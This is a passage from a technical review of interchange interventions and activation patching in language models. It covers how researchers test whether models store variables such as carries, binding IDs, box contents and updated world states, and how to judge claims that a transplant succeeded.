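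Dalton's search for a carry is a useful test because the causal model predicts every digit of the answer. Dalton applied Boundless DAS to two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training. For each version, Dalton tried four layers and two positions in the text, and the table gives the results for the selected combination of layer and position.

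| | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions kept, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Complete predicted answer, pairs used for choosing | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Complete predicted answer, new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Digit in the chosen column changed, new pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged, new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Out of 64 new pairs, the swap gave the complete predicted answer once in the first version and eight times in the second.

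The reported scores don't establish that this failure is overfitting. The subspaces also failed on the pairs that Dalton used to choose them, and the paper does not give their success rate on the training pairs. A high training score with a low score on new pairs would show overfitting, while low scores on both would mean that the search never found a working swap. A published result should therefore include both scores.

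### Other variables moved too

Suppose the base story is "Box 1 holds the key. Box 2 holds the coin." and the source story is "Box 1 holds the ring. Box 2 holds the cup." An experimenter swaps a subspace at the final full stop to transplant the contents of box 2. If the story then continues "Box 2 holds the", the model should answer "cup". The answer for box 1 should still be "key". If it becomes "ring", the subspace carried the contents of both boxes.

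This check works only if the two stories also differ in the variable that should stay fixed. If box 1 held the key in both, the answer would be "key" even if the swap had copied everything.

Muratore and Mathis train with the requirement that a swap change only the intended variable. When they swap a city's continent, a question about the continent should get the source's answer, while a question about the language should keep the same answer probabilities as before the swap. Comparing probabilities is stricter than checking that the top answer stays the same, because a swap can make an answer much less likely without replacing it.

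A swap that does nothing passes any test that only checks whether the other variables stay the same. When Dalton copied whole activations instead of a learned subspace, the other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, but the swap never gave the complete predicted answer. A paper needs to report both rates, ideally with the share of pairs on which the target changed and everything else stayed the same.

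### Comparison runs for any swap

**Random subspaces.** Large subspaces move a lot of information whichever directions they span. On average, a random subspace of k dimensions out of d copies k/d of the squared difference between two activations. For the carry subspace found with Boundless DAS, that share is about half. Steele and colleagues therefore report how far a trained subspace exceeds random ones of equal size. Dalton applied the same idea to single directions by moving activations along a carry probe's direction, then equally far along three random directions at right angles to it. The probe's direction favoured the predicted answer by only 0.004 in log odds in one version of the model and −0.002 in the other, which is no better than chance.

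**Untrained models.** Comparing a trained subspace with a random one is a weak test, because training can also find accidental ways to succeed. A stronger control is to train a new subspace on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the new subspace scores as well as the original, the score does not depend on anything the model learned. Randomising only the component under test, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, shows whether that component's learned weights matter. A model trained on a shuffled corpus is a closer comparison than an untrained one.

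**Null pairs.** A learned subspace should leave the answers to null pairs unchanged, since both texts describe the same state.

**Removing the subspace.** The tests so far insert information from another run. Another test runs the model on a single text and subtracts the activation's component in the subspace, or sets it to its average. If the model normally uses the subspace, its answers about the variable should get worse while other answers stay the same. Steele and colleagues use this test to check that the model relies on their subspaces in ordinary runs.

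Removal does not expose the unused pathway described above. In the three-unit network with x = 1, subtracting the component along the misleading mixture gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as removing the third unit. Subtracting the mixture disturbs the balance between the two cancelling signals just as the swap did, so removal cannot replace the comparison with the whole vector.

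### What a failed swap shows

If a swap fails, at least one of these claims is wrong: that the model has this variable, that it stores the variable at this site and in this form, and that it uses the variable on these inputs. The failure does not show which.

Dalton's probes read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% accuracy in one version of the model and 74% in the other, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The probes could partly decode the carry, but none of the interventions controlled it reliably. Dalton lists several possible reasons. The model may spread the carry over several tokens or layers, or store it non-linearly. The experiment may have used the wrong sites, or the training may have missed a good subspace. The model may also add numbers without anything that corresponds to a carry.

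Partial effects can help show whether a site holds any relevant information. On the 64 controlled pairs, copying whole activations had an average effect of almost zero. On 15 pairs taken from the model's own written solutions, the same kind of swap multiplied the odds of the predicted digit by about 1.2 to 1.5. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the sample is small and the controlled test had failed, but it is still a reason not to conclude that the site holds nothing relevant.

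The number of pairs limits what a failure can rule out. With no successes in 64 independent pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at the usual 95% level. This is enough to reject the claim that the site controls the answer in general, but the test could easily miss a rare subgroup of inputs on which the site does control it.

A failure is more informative if the same procedure works on another variable in the same model. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, DAS moved the answer letter on every pair at its best layer in Llama-3.1, but did little better than chance on the carry. A bug in the code is therefore unlikely to explain the poor result.

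### Judging a published claim

- Do the successful swaps include answers that differ from the source's own answer?
- Does the swap also work at the embedding layer? If so, it may only replace a word.
- If the study learned a subspace, does copying the whole vector at that site change the answer too?
- Is the map linear? If not, how well does the same kind of map score on an untrained model?
- How do the scores on training pairs compare with those on new objects and new wording?
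- Do other questions keep their answers, in pairs where those answers could have changed?
- What do random subspaces of the same size and null pairs score?
- If the result is negative, did the method succeed on any other variable in the same model, and how many pairs did the study test?

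## Transplanting what a container holds

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran an early transplant of a described situation, using two small encoder-decoder transformers, BART and T5. The encoder reads the whole text in both directions and produces a vector for each token, and the decoder writes a continuation from those vectors. The vectors for an early sentence can therefore reflect later events, which is impossible in models that read only left to right.

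### Emptying two beakers

The texts come from Alchemy, a dataset of instructions for handling beakers of coloured liquid. Each text first lists what every beaker contains, in the form "the second beaker has 3 red", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to write the next instruction. The transplant had four steps:

1. Encode a base text that lists the beakers and then drains beaker 1 completely.
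2. Encode a source text with the same list that drains beaker 2 instead.
3. In the base encoding, replace the vectors for the opening description of beaker 2 with those from the source.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction.

The base text ends with beaker 1 empty and beaker 2 full, and the source text ends with the opposite. The mixture combines the base text's vectors for the description of beaker 1 with the source text's vectors for the description of beaker 2. If these vectors hold each beaker's current state, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes that situation. The copied words are the same in both texts, so the swap cannot succeed by carrying over a different word.

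An instruction is consistent with an empty beaker if it doesn't drain, pour or mix that beaker. The table gives the percentage of consistent continuations, with BART first and T5 second.

| Encoding | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Source | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| Mixture | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

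Without a swap, at most 20.4% of BART's continuations and 37.9% of T5's fit a world with two empty beakers. The swap raised these shares to 57.7% and 75.4%. It also made both models somewhat worse at treating beaker 1 as empty, so it disturbed more than the state of beaker 2.

This result is old and narrow in scope. The instructions came from templates, and the models had been fine-tuned on the same kind of text. The swap tested only one value, emptiness, so it doesn't show that transplanting "3 red" would work. Emptiness may be unusually easy to transplant: when Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the beakers' final contents from BART, 63% of its mistakes were to label a beaker empty. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the models' wrong continuations come from wrong internal states or from something else.

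### Binding IDs

The beaker experiment replaces a whole description, so it can't show what connects a particular amount of liquid to a particular beaker, a connection researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok", which requires linking Bob to Thailand rather than France.

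Their hypothesis is that the model attaches the same abstract tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France get tag 1, and Bob and Thailand get tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. In the simplest version, the activation at a country's token is a sum,

activation = f(country) + b(tag),

and names work the same way with their own vectors.

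The hypothesis makes two predictions. The first is factorizability: the activations at a name or country hold only that word's content and its tag, so one can replace them without affecting the other pair. Suppose the first pair in the source text is Carol and Italy. The predicted answers are:

| Copied into the first pair | Asked about Alice | Asked about Carol | Asked about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
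| Nothing | Paris | no clear answer | Bangkok |
| The country | Rome | no clear answer | Bangkok |
| The name | no clear answer | Paris | Bangkok |
| Both | no clear answer | Rome | Bangkok |

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B by swapping activations at the chosen word in every layer and freezing the rest of the context. The average log probabilities followed the predicted pattern. After a country swap, for example, the model favoured the new country's capital for the first person and still gave the old answer for the second. After they swapped both words, the possible answers were almost equally likely when the model was asked about the original name.

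The second prediction is position independence. If the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where the tagged words stand. LLaMA applies position information inside attention instead of storing it in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change where an activation appears to be in the text. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. If apparent position carried the binding, the answers should have reversed. Swapping the names changed almost nothing, and swapping the countries had a small effect because a country that appeared later became more likely whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it when they measure accuracy.

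They also switched the tags directly. Averaging the difference between the second and first countries over 500 samples cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags without moving either country. The table measures accuracy against the original text, so 0% means the answers have reversed.

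| Tags switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Switching both sets of tags restored the matches, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This edit uses an average difference instead of one source run, so it is closer to steering than to an interchange intervention, but it isolates the tag, which copying a whole activation can't do.

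The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and put back differences from another task. Accuracy was 80% with differences from texts about people's favourite foods and 71% with differences from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own differences and 31% with random vectors. Guessing would give 33%. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

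Binding IDs affect which source to choose for a box experiment. Copying "cup" from the second clause of the source into the second clause of the base also copies tag 2. This is harmless because the "coin" it replaces had the same tag. But if "cup" comes from the first clause of the source, it carries tag 1. Under the hypothesis, two objects would then match box 1 and none would match box 2, so the swap could fail even though the cup's identity was copied correctly.

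### The order of the boxes

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, identified what such a tag may consist of. Each of their texts lists seven objects and their boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected activations at the box label in this final phrase and looked for the directions along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the value along one direction is lowest for the first box in the list and rises with each later one. They call this information about order an ordering ID.

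Moving the activation at "Z" one step along this direction in layer 8 changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps should have given the fourth object, "coat", but the model answered "map" again. The edits are imprecise because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within one range or skip the next.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction simply records how far into the text a word comes. They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were no longer related, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The correlation between the ordering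 IDs of objects and boxes fell only slightly, so the direction mainly encodes order rather than the fact that an object is in a box.

These edits have no source run, and they affect only the box label in the question. They don't show how the model assigns the order when it first reads the list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a related binding subspace changes answers in the same way even when the text is perturbed, for example by shuffling.

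### A circuit for boxes that never change

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how the order gets from the question to the answer. They gave Llama-7B similar lists of seven boxes whose contents never change. The model named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Path patching led them to 72 attention heads in four groups, which work in this order:

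1. Five heads at the box label's first mention collect information about its clause.
2. Twenty heads at the label in the question pick up the position of that clause.
3. Seven heads at the last token bring the position there.
4. Forty heads at the last token use the position to attend to the right object and copy it.

When the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, the model still reached 66% accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored 0%. Removing the third group of heads reduced the isolated circuit's accuracy to 2% but the full model's only to 23%, so other heads in the full model can partly compensate.

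To find out what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues used sources that predict different answers. The base text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ends with "Box X contains the". The source texts put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, but end with different questions:

| End of the source text | Variable under test | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
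| Box B contains the | Object | cup |
| Box Y contains the | Box label | pot |
| Box C contains the | Position | cross |

All forty heads in the last group carried the object. Five of the seven heads that bring the position to the last token passed the position test, as did fourteen of the twenty that detect that position. No group mainly carried the box label. The model therefore seems to turn "Box X" into something like "the first clause" and then retrieve the object mentioned there.

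"Position" here probably means a count of the clauses that put an object in a box. Prakash and colleagues swapped the heads that transmit the position while changing the wording of the source. The swap produced the object at the expected position 38% of the time when the source had extra words between an object and its box, and 35% when it began with unrelated text. The rate fell to 25% when the source began with an extra clause about another box, presumably because that clause shifted the count. All three rates are low, which suggests that position alone doesn't determine the answer in a list of seven boxes.

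### Three ways to find the right box

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found two other mechanisms that work alongside position. The three differ in what the model brings to the last token before it retrieves the answer:

- The positional mechanism brings the number of the relevant clause, such as "third".
- The lexical mechanism brings the word in the question, such as "pen", and looks for the clause that contains it.
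- The reflexive mechanism brings a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model then follows to that token.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "the rock is in box N", the label comes after "rock", so the activation at "rock" cannot contain anything about box N. If the question is "What is in box N?", the model therefore can't find the rock by searching for an object marked with "N". But the activation at "N" can store a pointer back to "rock", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

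One pair of inputs separates all three mechanisms. The base puts a bottle in box C, a pen in A, a ball in Q and a rock in N, in that order, and asks for the rock's box. The source starts with the bottle in Q, followed by the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and asks for the pen's box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole residual vector at the last token, using the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The possible results are:

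| What the swap moves | What the base run then looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position, "third" | The third clause, about the ball | Q |
| The word "pen" | The clause about the pen | A |
| The pointer to "C" | The token "C" | C |
| Nothing relevant | The clause about the rock | N |

"C" is also the source's own answer, so the third row could mean that the swap carried over the finished answer. To check this, they used sources whose answer doesn't appear anywhere in the base text. The model should still output a finished answer, but a pointer would have no token to point to. In Gemma-2 2B, swaps at the usual layer didn't produce the source's answer, but swaps one layer later did. The later swaps show that the model can output a word absent from the text, so the earlier vector must have held a pointer.

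### What happens as the list grows

With three clauses, the positional mechanism explains most answers, which fits the earlier studies of short lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of clauses to 20. Position still dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers after a swap. Many of the answers that no mechanism exactly predicted came from clauses near the transplanted position, so the model seems to locate the clause only approximately.

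The other two mechanisms matter most in the middle of the list. The model relies more on the reflexive pointer when the answer comes first in its clause, and more on the word in the question when the answer comes last. With three items per clause and the answer in the middle, it uses both.

Longer lists also make longer texts, so text length alone might have weakened the positional signal. To test this, the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until every text was as long as the one with 20 clauses. The results changed only slightly, so the number of clauses matters more than the number of tokens. The overall pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

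Spreading about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses weakened the lexical mechanism and left almost no positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

### One causal model with three variables

No single mechanism predicts these results, so they combined all three in one causal model. Let P be the clause that the transplanted position indicates, L the clause that contains the transplanted word, and R the clause that contains the token the pointer refers to. The score of the candidate answer in clause i is

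Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex[L] × 1[i = L] + w_ref[R] × 1[i = R].

The first term is a bell curve centred on clause P, so it also adds to the scores of neighbouring clauses. Its width σ depends on P, so the curve can be narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of exactly one clause. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

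If P = 6, L = 14 and R = 10, for example, clause 6 gets the most support from position, clauses 5 and 7 get slightly less, and clauses 14 and 10 each get a separate boost. The weights determine which clause gets the most support overall. Unlike the causal models for two boxes, this one predicts a distribution instead of one correct answer.

To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination of P, L and R in a list of 20 clauses and averaged the resulting probabilities. This gave 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 average distributions, of which they used 70% for fitting. They compared the predictions with held-out distributions using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B on texts about musicians, by the answer's position in its clause.

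| Causal model | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A model that relies only on the exact position does worse than one that gives every clause the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one clause, often the wrong one. Removing the lexical term has little effect when the answer comes first, and removing the reflexive term has little effect when the answer comes last, which matches the separate swap results.

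The score of 0.95 measures the causal model's agreement with probabilities averaged over many swaps, after the researchers had fitted the weights to similar data. It doesn't mean that the model predicts 95% of individual answers. Still, the results on held-out combinations and the large drops when a term is missing are good evidence that all three signals contribute.

### Did the contents move, or only a pointer?

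Dai and colleagues make Llama2-7B continue "Box Z contains the" with "stone" by changing only the label in the question. This doesn't show that they have put the stone in box Z. The stone's activation in the list stayed the same, and if the ordering account is right, the model only retrieved the stone from box M's clause. Swapping in the last token's activation from a source run has the same problem, because it can change the answer by moving a position, a word from the question or a pointer, without changing the model's record of any box.

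Using different objects in the source and the base helps distinguish these cases. If the answer becomes an object that only the source mentions, the swap has moved the contents or the finished answer. If it becomes another object from the base, the swap has probably moved information the model uses to locate the answer.

The effect of a swap also depends on where it is made. Feng and Steinhardt's country swaps replaced the content at the country's own token, and the model then used the new country to answer. Swaps at the question or the last token often affect a later stage, when the model selects what to retrieve. The causal model from the earlier two-box example has a variable for the contents of box 2, but a network may have no single site for it. The network may keep the object at one token and the box label at another, with matching tags that let later layers connect them. Belief stories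 involve a similar lookup, which Prakash, Shapira and colleagues call a lookback.

A pointer could explain part of the beaker result. In both texts, the last instruction drains a beaker. If the source's description of beaker 2 held a pointer to "the last instruction" instead of the value "empty", the decoder could follow it in the mixture and still find a drain instruction, though one about beaker 1. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out. Using a source that drains beaker 2 earlier and ends with a different instruction would help distinguish between the two explanations.

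But models don't always use pointers. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception when Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model, classified film reviews using lettered options. The base input listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the source input swapped the letters. They copied only the activations at the end of each option, for the token "ative" or "itive" and the whitespace after it. If the model relied on binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, because the labels were the same and in the same order in both inputs. Instead, the model switched almost completely to the source's letters. In this task, the activations at the end of each option seem to contain the letter itself, so copying them moved the letter directly.

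## Transplanting a state that has been updated

In most of the box texts so far, the contents never change after the opening description, so a model can answer by finding the right clause and copying its object. This fails once the contents change. Suppose box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and then somebody swaps the contents of R and S. Box R now holds the sock, but the only clause that mentions the sock puts it in box S. To transplant the current contents of box R, an experimenter needs a site that holds the updated value, and the model may not have one.

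### Two ways to handle an event

The model could update its record after each event. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "rabbit" and "sock" cannot change when the exchange comes later. The model would have to store the new contents at the tokens that describe the exchange, or after them. Alternatively, it could keep the original pairs and some trace of the exchange, and work out the answer only when a question names a box.

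A transplant made before the question can tell these apart. Suppose the source has the same boxes and objects but exchanges R and T. The experimenter copies the activation at the full stop after the exchange into the base, then asks about each box:

| Question | Base, no transplant | The full stop holds a rewritten record | The full stop holds no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box R | sock | toy | sock |
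| Box S | rabbit | sock | rabbit |
| Box T | toy | rabbit | toy |

The full stop is a good site for the transplant because both stories share it. Copying the activations at the box names as well would replace the event itself, so a model that works out the state later would also give the source story's three answers.

A transplant at the last token before the answer can succeed whether the model rewrites its record or works the answer out later, since the answer has to reach that token either way. It is more informative to trace how the sock's identity gets there. It should pass through the tokens of the exchange if the model rewrites its record, but stay at the sock's first mention until the model retrieves it for the question if the answer is worked out later.

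### Adding objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses texts with seven boxes and up to twelve events that put an object into a box, remove one or move one. The study starts with probes at the final "the" of a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicts which box holds it, if any, and a local probe predicts only whether the object is in the named box. In CodeLlama-13B, a model fine-tuned on code, the global probes scored below 0.3 on the objects that the text mentions, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes scored nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5.

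By that token, the input has already identified the relevant box, so the contents of the other six are of little use there. Probes at the events are a better test of rewriting. At the box number in each event, probes for that box's current contents found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the final "the", these figures were 63% and 57%. But the researchers trained the event probes only on the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers. They also gave the models no worked examples. In that setting, Llama-3.1-70B, which showed a similar pattern, listed the exact contents of a box in only 26% to 56% of cases, depending on the number of events. With two examples, it did so in 55% to 92% of cases, so the researchers ran the probes in a setting where the model often failed to track the contents.

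The model seems to combine the events in parallel at the final token, rather than going through them one by one in successive layers. Probes for the box's earlier states peaked at about the same layers as probes for its final state. If the model processed the events in sequence, the probes for earlier states should have peaked in earlier layers.

The study also used transplants for put events. In the source, the boxes come in a different order and all the objects are new. Copying the middle-layer activation at the final "the" made CodeLlama predict the base's objects at the source's positions, as it did for lists that never change. The researchers then learned one subspace for finding objects from the opening description and another for finding objects added by a later event. Each subspace worked about equally well for both kinds of object, so the model finds an added object in much the same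 way as an original one.

When a box should contain both original and added objects, CodeLlama usually lists only one group. The first object it lists is right in 91% of texts, but the full list is right in only 19%. This looks more like separate lookups than like reading from an updated list.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to study with transplants because it makes the model *not* predict a word. Many possible source inputs also describe impossible removals, such as taking a hat out of a box that has no hat. The researchers therefore compared the same text with and without a removal. Adding the removal raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, by a smaller amount, when it was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

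Probes at both the object word and the box number could read whether an object had been removed from a box. Erasing the probe's directions at the object word in an early layer made the model include the object in its answer again, while erasing them at the box number did not. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the object as removed but doesn't specify the box.

In the original dataset, each object appears in only one box, so suppressing it everywhere always gives the right answer. The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where that would be wrong. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how many of those failures the researchers repaired by erasing the tag in the best single layer. The table lists CodeLlama-13B first and Llama-3.1-70B second.

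| Situation | Object wrongly left out | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The pills are the fairest test, since an instruction to remove a hat that isn't there might confuse a person too. Llama almost never lost the returning peach, so the larger model must be somewhat sensitive to the order of events. Its 50% repair rate for the peach is based on about three texts. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag helps least with the peach, probably because the model also has to determine that the put event came last.

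### Redirecting the lookup after an exchange

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* uses transplants to study how a model tracks an exchange of two boxes. In Gemma-2 9B, information about the object's identity went from its first mention to the colon after "Answer" in the later layers, without passing through the tokens that describe the exchange. For the two boxes, by contrast, transplants at their first mentions had little effect, but transplants at the exchange and at later tokens changed the answer.

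The study also compares transplants at the full stop after the exchange with transplants at the final colon. Those at the full stop affected only the answer about one particular box, while those at the colon had a stronger effect whichever box was asked about. The full stop therefore holds some information about the exchange, but not a complete updated list of the boxes' contents. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an additional exchange as a distraction.

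The researchers used path patching to identify 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still ranked the right object above the other candidates 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. But with only the 38 identified heads intact, the average margin in favour of the right object was 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87 in the full model.

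The circuit works in four stages. One head passes on information about the exchange, and nine others use it to find the clause that is now relevant. Another 17 move the resulting pointer to the colon, and the last 11 retrieve the object.

The swap of attention patterns described earlier, which raised the logit of the object at the source's position by 6.79, used this group of 17. In the base, the right answer after the exchange is "sock", from the second clause. The source has different objects and lists the two boxes in the opposite order, so its own answer, "egg", comes from its first clause. The swap therefore raised the logit of "rabbit", from the base's first clause. In the control pair, which changed only the objects, the swap raised the logit of the source's object by only 0.26. "Rabbit" is the answer to neither input, so its gain is good evidence for a pointer, although the paper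 doesn't report how often it became the model's top answer.

The pointer seems to depend on binding IDs, the tags that link a box to its object. Changing either the tag in the heads' queries or the tags in the keys sent Gemma's attention to the wrong clause. Changing both made the queries and keys match again and largely cancelled the effect. In Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, the two changes did not cancel, so these models may redirect the lookup in another way.

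### A successful transplant of an outdated value

In the box texts, the correct object is always a word the model can copy. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used histories that don't state the new value. The text first lists which files are locked. It then describes events that toggle a particular file's lock, without stating whether the file is now locked or unlocked.

Qwen3-8B answered questions about the locks without writing out any reasoning. When a file's lock had not changed since the text last gave its value, a locked file received a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one 99% of the time. After an odd number of toggles, this fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model favoured the old value.

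Transplants could still move this old value. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories in which a file's lock starts with opposite values and is toggled once. In 53 of 122 pairs, both Qwen's answer about the lock and its next command followed the outdated value. In these pairs, copying the history's activations from one run into the other produced 81% of the full change in the command's log probability. The answer about the lock depended mostly on the activations at the question's tokens, and copying those produced 74% of the full change.

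These transplants moved the output towards the source's own output, but a causal model with a variable for the *current* lock predicts a change in the opposite direction. An experimenter who only checked for movement towards the source's output would wrongly call them successful. Experimenters have to work out the prediction by applying the events rather than taking it from the source's output.

### Permutations

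Some networks do build up intermediate results. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to follow rearrangements of three or five objects. Each token is one rearrangement, and the model must give the current order after every token.

A transformer could use several algorithms to compute the result of a sequence of rearrangements. A sequential algorithm applies them one at a time, using one layer for each. A parallel algorithm, which is possible for three objects, computes the result in a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is. An associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then fours, then eights.

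To distinguish them, Li and colleagues used a base and a source that differ only in the first rearrangement. At one layer, they copied all activations from the start of the source up to a chosen token. The final answer should follow the source only if the copied stretch reaches far enough to include the place from which later layers get the effect of the first rearrangement. For a sequence of eight tokens, the algorithms predict:

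| Algorithm | Tokens to copy after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Layers needed for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | 99 |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | 7 |
| Parallel | 1 at first, then all 8 once the result is ready | the same as for 8 tokens |

A fourth possibility, the parity-associative algorithm, combines two of these. It computes the parity of a rearrangement in parallel in early layers and works out the rest associatively. Parity is whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of exchanges of two objects. A short transplant in the middle layers should then carry over everything about the order except its parity.

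The trained models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and none matched the sequential or parallel one. Sometimes which of the two a model matched depended only on the order of the training data. Li and colleagues point out that matching a pattern is necessary for using the corresponding algorithm but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

If a model uses the associative algorithm, the fourth token after layer 2 holds the order of the objects after four rearrangements, which is an intermediate state of the world. The eighth token at that layer holds another intermediate result, the combined effect of rearrangements five to eight. This is a rule for changing any order into another, not a state of the world.

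Other transformers keep only part of the state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained one for five million steps to track the order of four objects. It stayed at least 75% accurate only up to the ninth rearrangement. From the 17th to the 100th, it got the parity of the order right 99.67% of the time but chose among the 12 orders with that parity no better than chance, so it had no complete state to transplant.

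Zhang and Li also studied recurrent networks, which pass a single state vector from one token to the next and so must update it. One network tracked rearrangements with 60 possible outcomes. A three-dimensional subspace of its state sorted these outcomes into 20 groups of three. After a transplant of this subspace, the network's predictions kept tracking the source's group as both runs received the same further rearrangements.

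### Running counts and object histories

Transplants can also carry an intermediate state forward in large language models not specially trained for the task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used sequences of identical items, in which no token states the running count. They copied the activations at the last eight to twelve items of the source sequence into the end of the base sequence, from an early layer (5 or 8) upwards. Then they added more items and asked for the total. If the base has 20 items, the source has 30, and five are added, a model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35, while one that counts the text again should answer 25.

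With gpt-oss-20b, the answer was exactly the source's count plus the new items in 10 of 13 tests. This happened less often with gemma-4-26b (9 of 20 tests) and gpt-oss-120b (7 of 18). Writing the base's own activations back changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, copying one, two or four items also had no effect, so a search over single tokens would have missed the count.

Dai and Fan then tried the method in gemma-4-26b on objects that change places. Their first design changed the last exchange in the source and copied the activations from that line. This changed all 144 answers to match the source's state. But when they asked what the last exchange had been, the model gave the source's version every time. The transplant had replaced the event, so they discarded the design.

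In the second design, the two histories differ only in the *first* of two exchanges, which the source either replaces or leaves out. The transplant copies only the activations at the second exchange's line, which has the same wording in both histories. The table shows how often the model gave the source's location for objects whose location should change.

| Objects | First exchange in the source | Transplant | Base's own activations written back | All of the source's stored activations |
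|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | replaced | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 3 | left out | 59% | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | replaced | 29% | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | left out | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | replaced | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | left out | 44% | 32% | 91% |

The third numerical column is a ceiling, and the second is the rate at which the model gives these locations without any real transplant. That rate is higher when the source leaves out the first exchange, probably because a model that overlooks the exchange makes the same mistake. The transplant raises the rate by 8 to 40 percentage points, so its effect is far from complete. The model's answers about the base's first exchange were still correct in every history, so the transplant transferred some of the event's consequences without changing the record of the event.

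These results are for immediate answers. When Dai and Fan let the model reason in writing first, it went back over the history, applied both exchanges, and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases despite the transplant.

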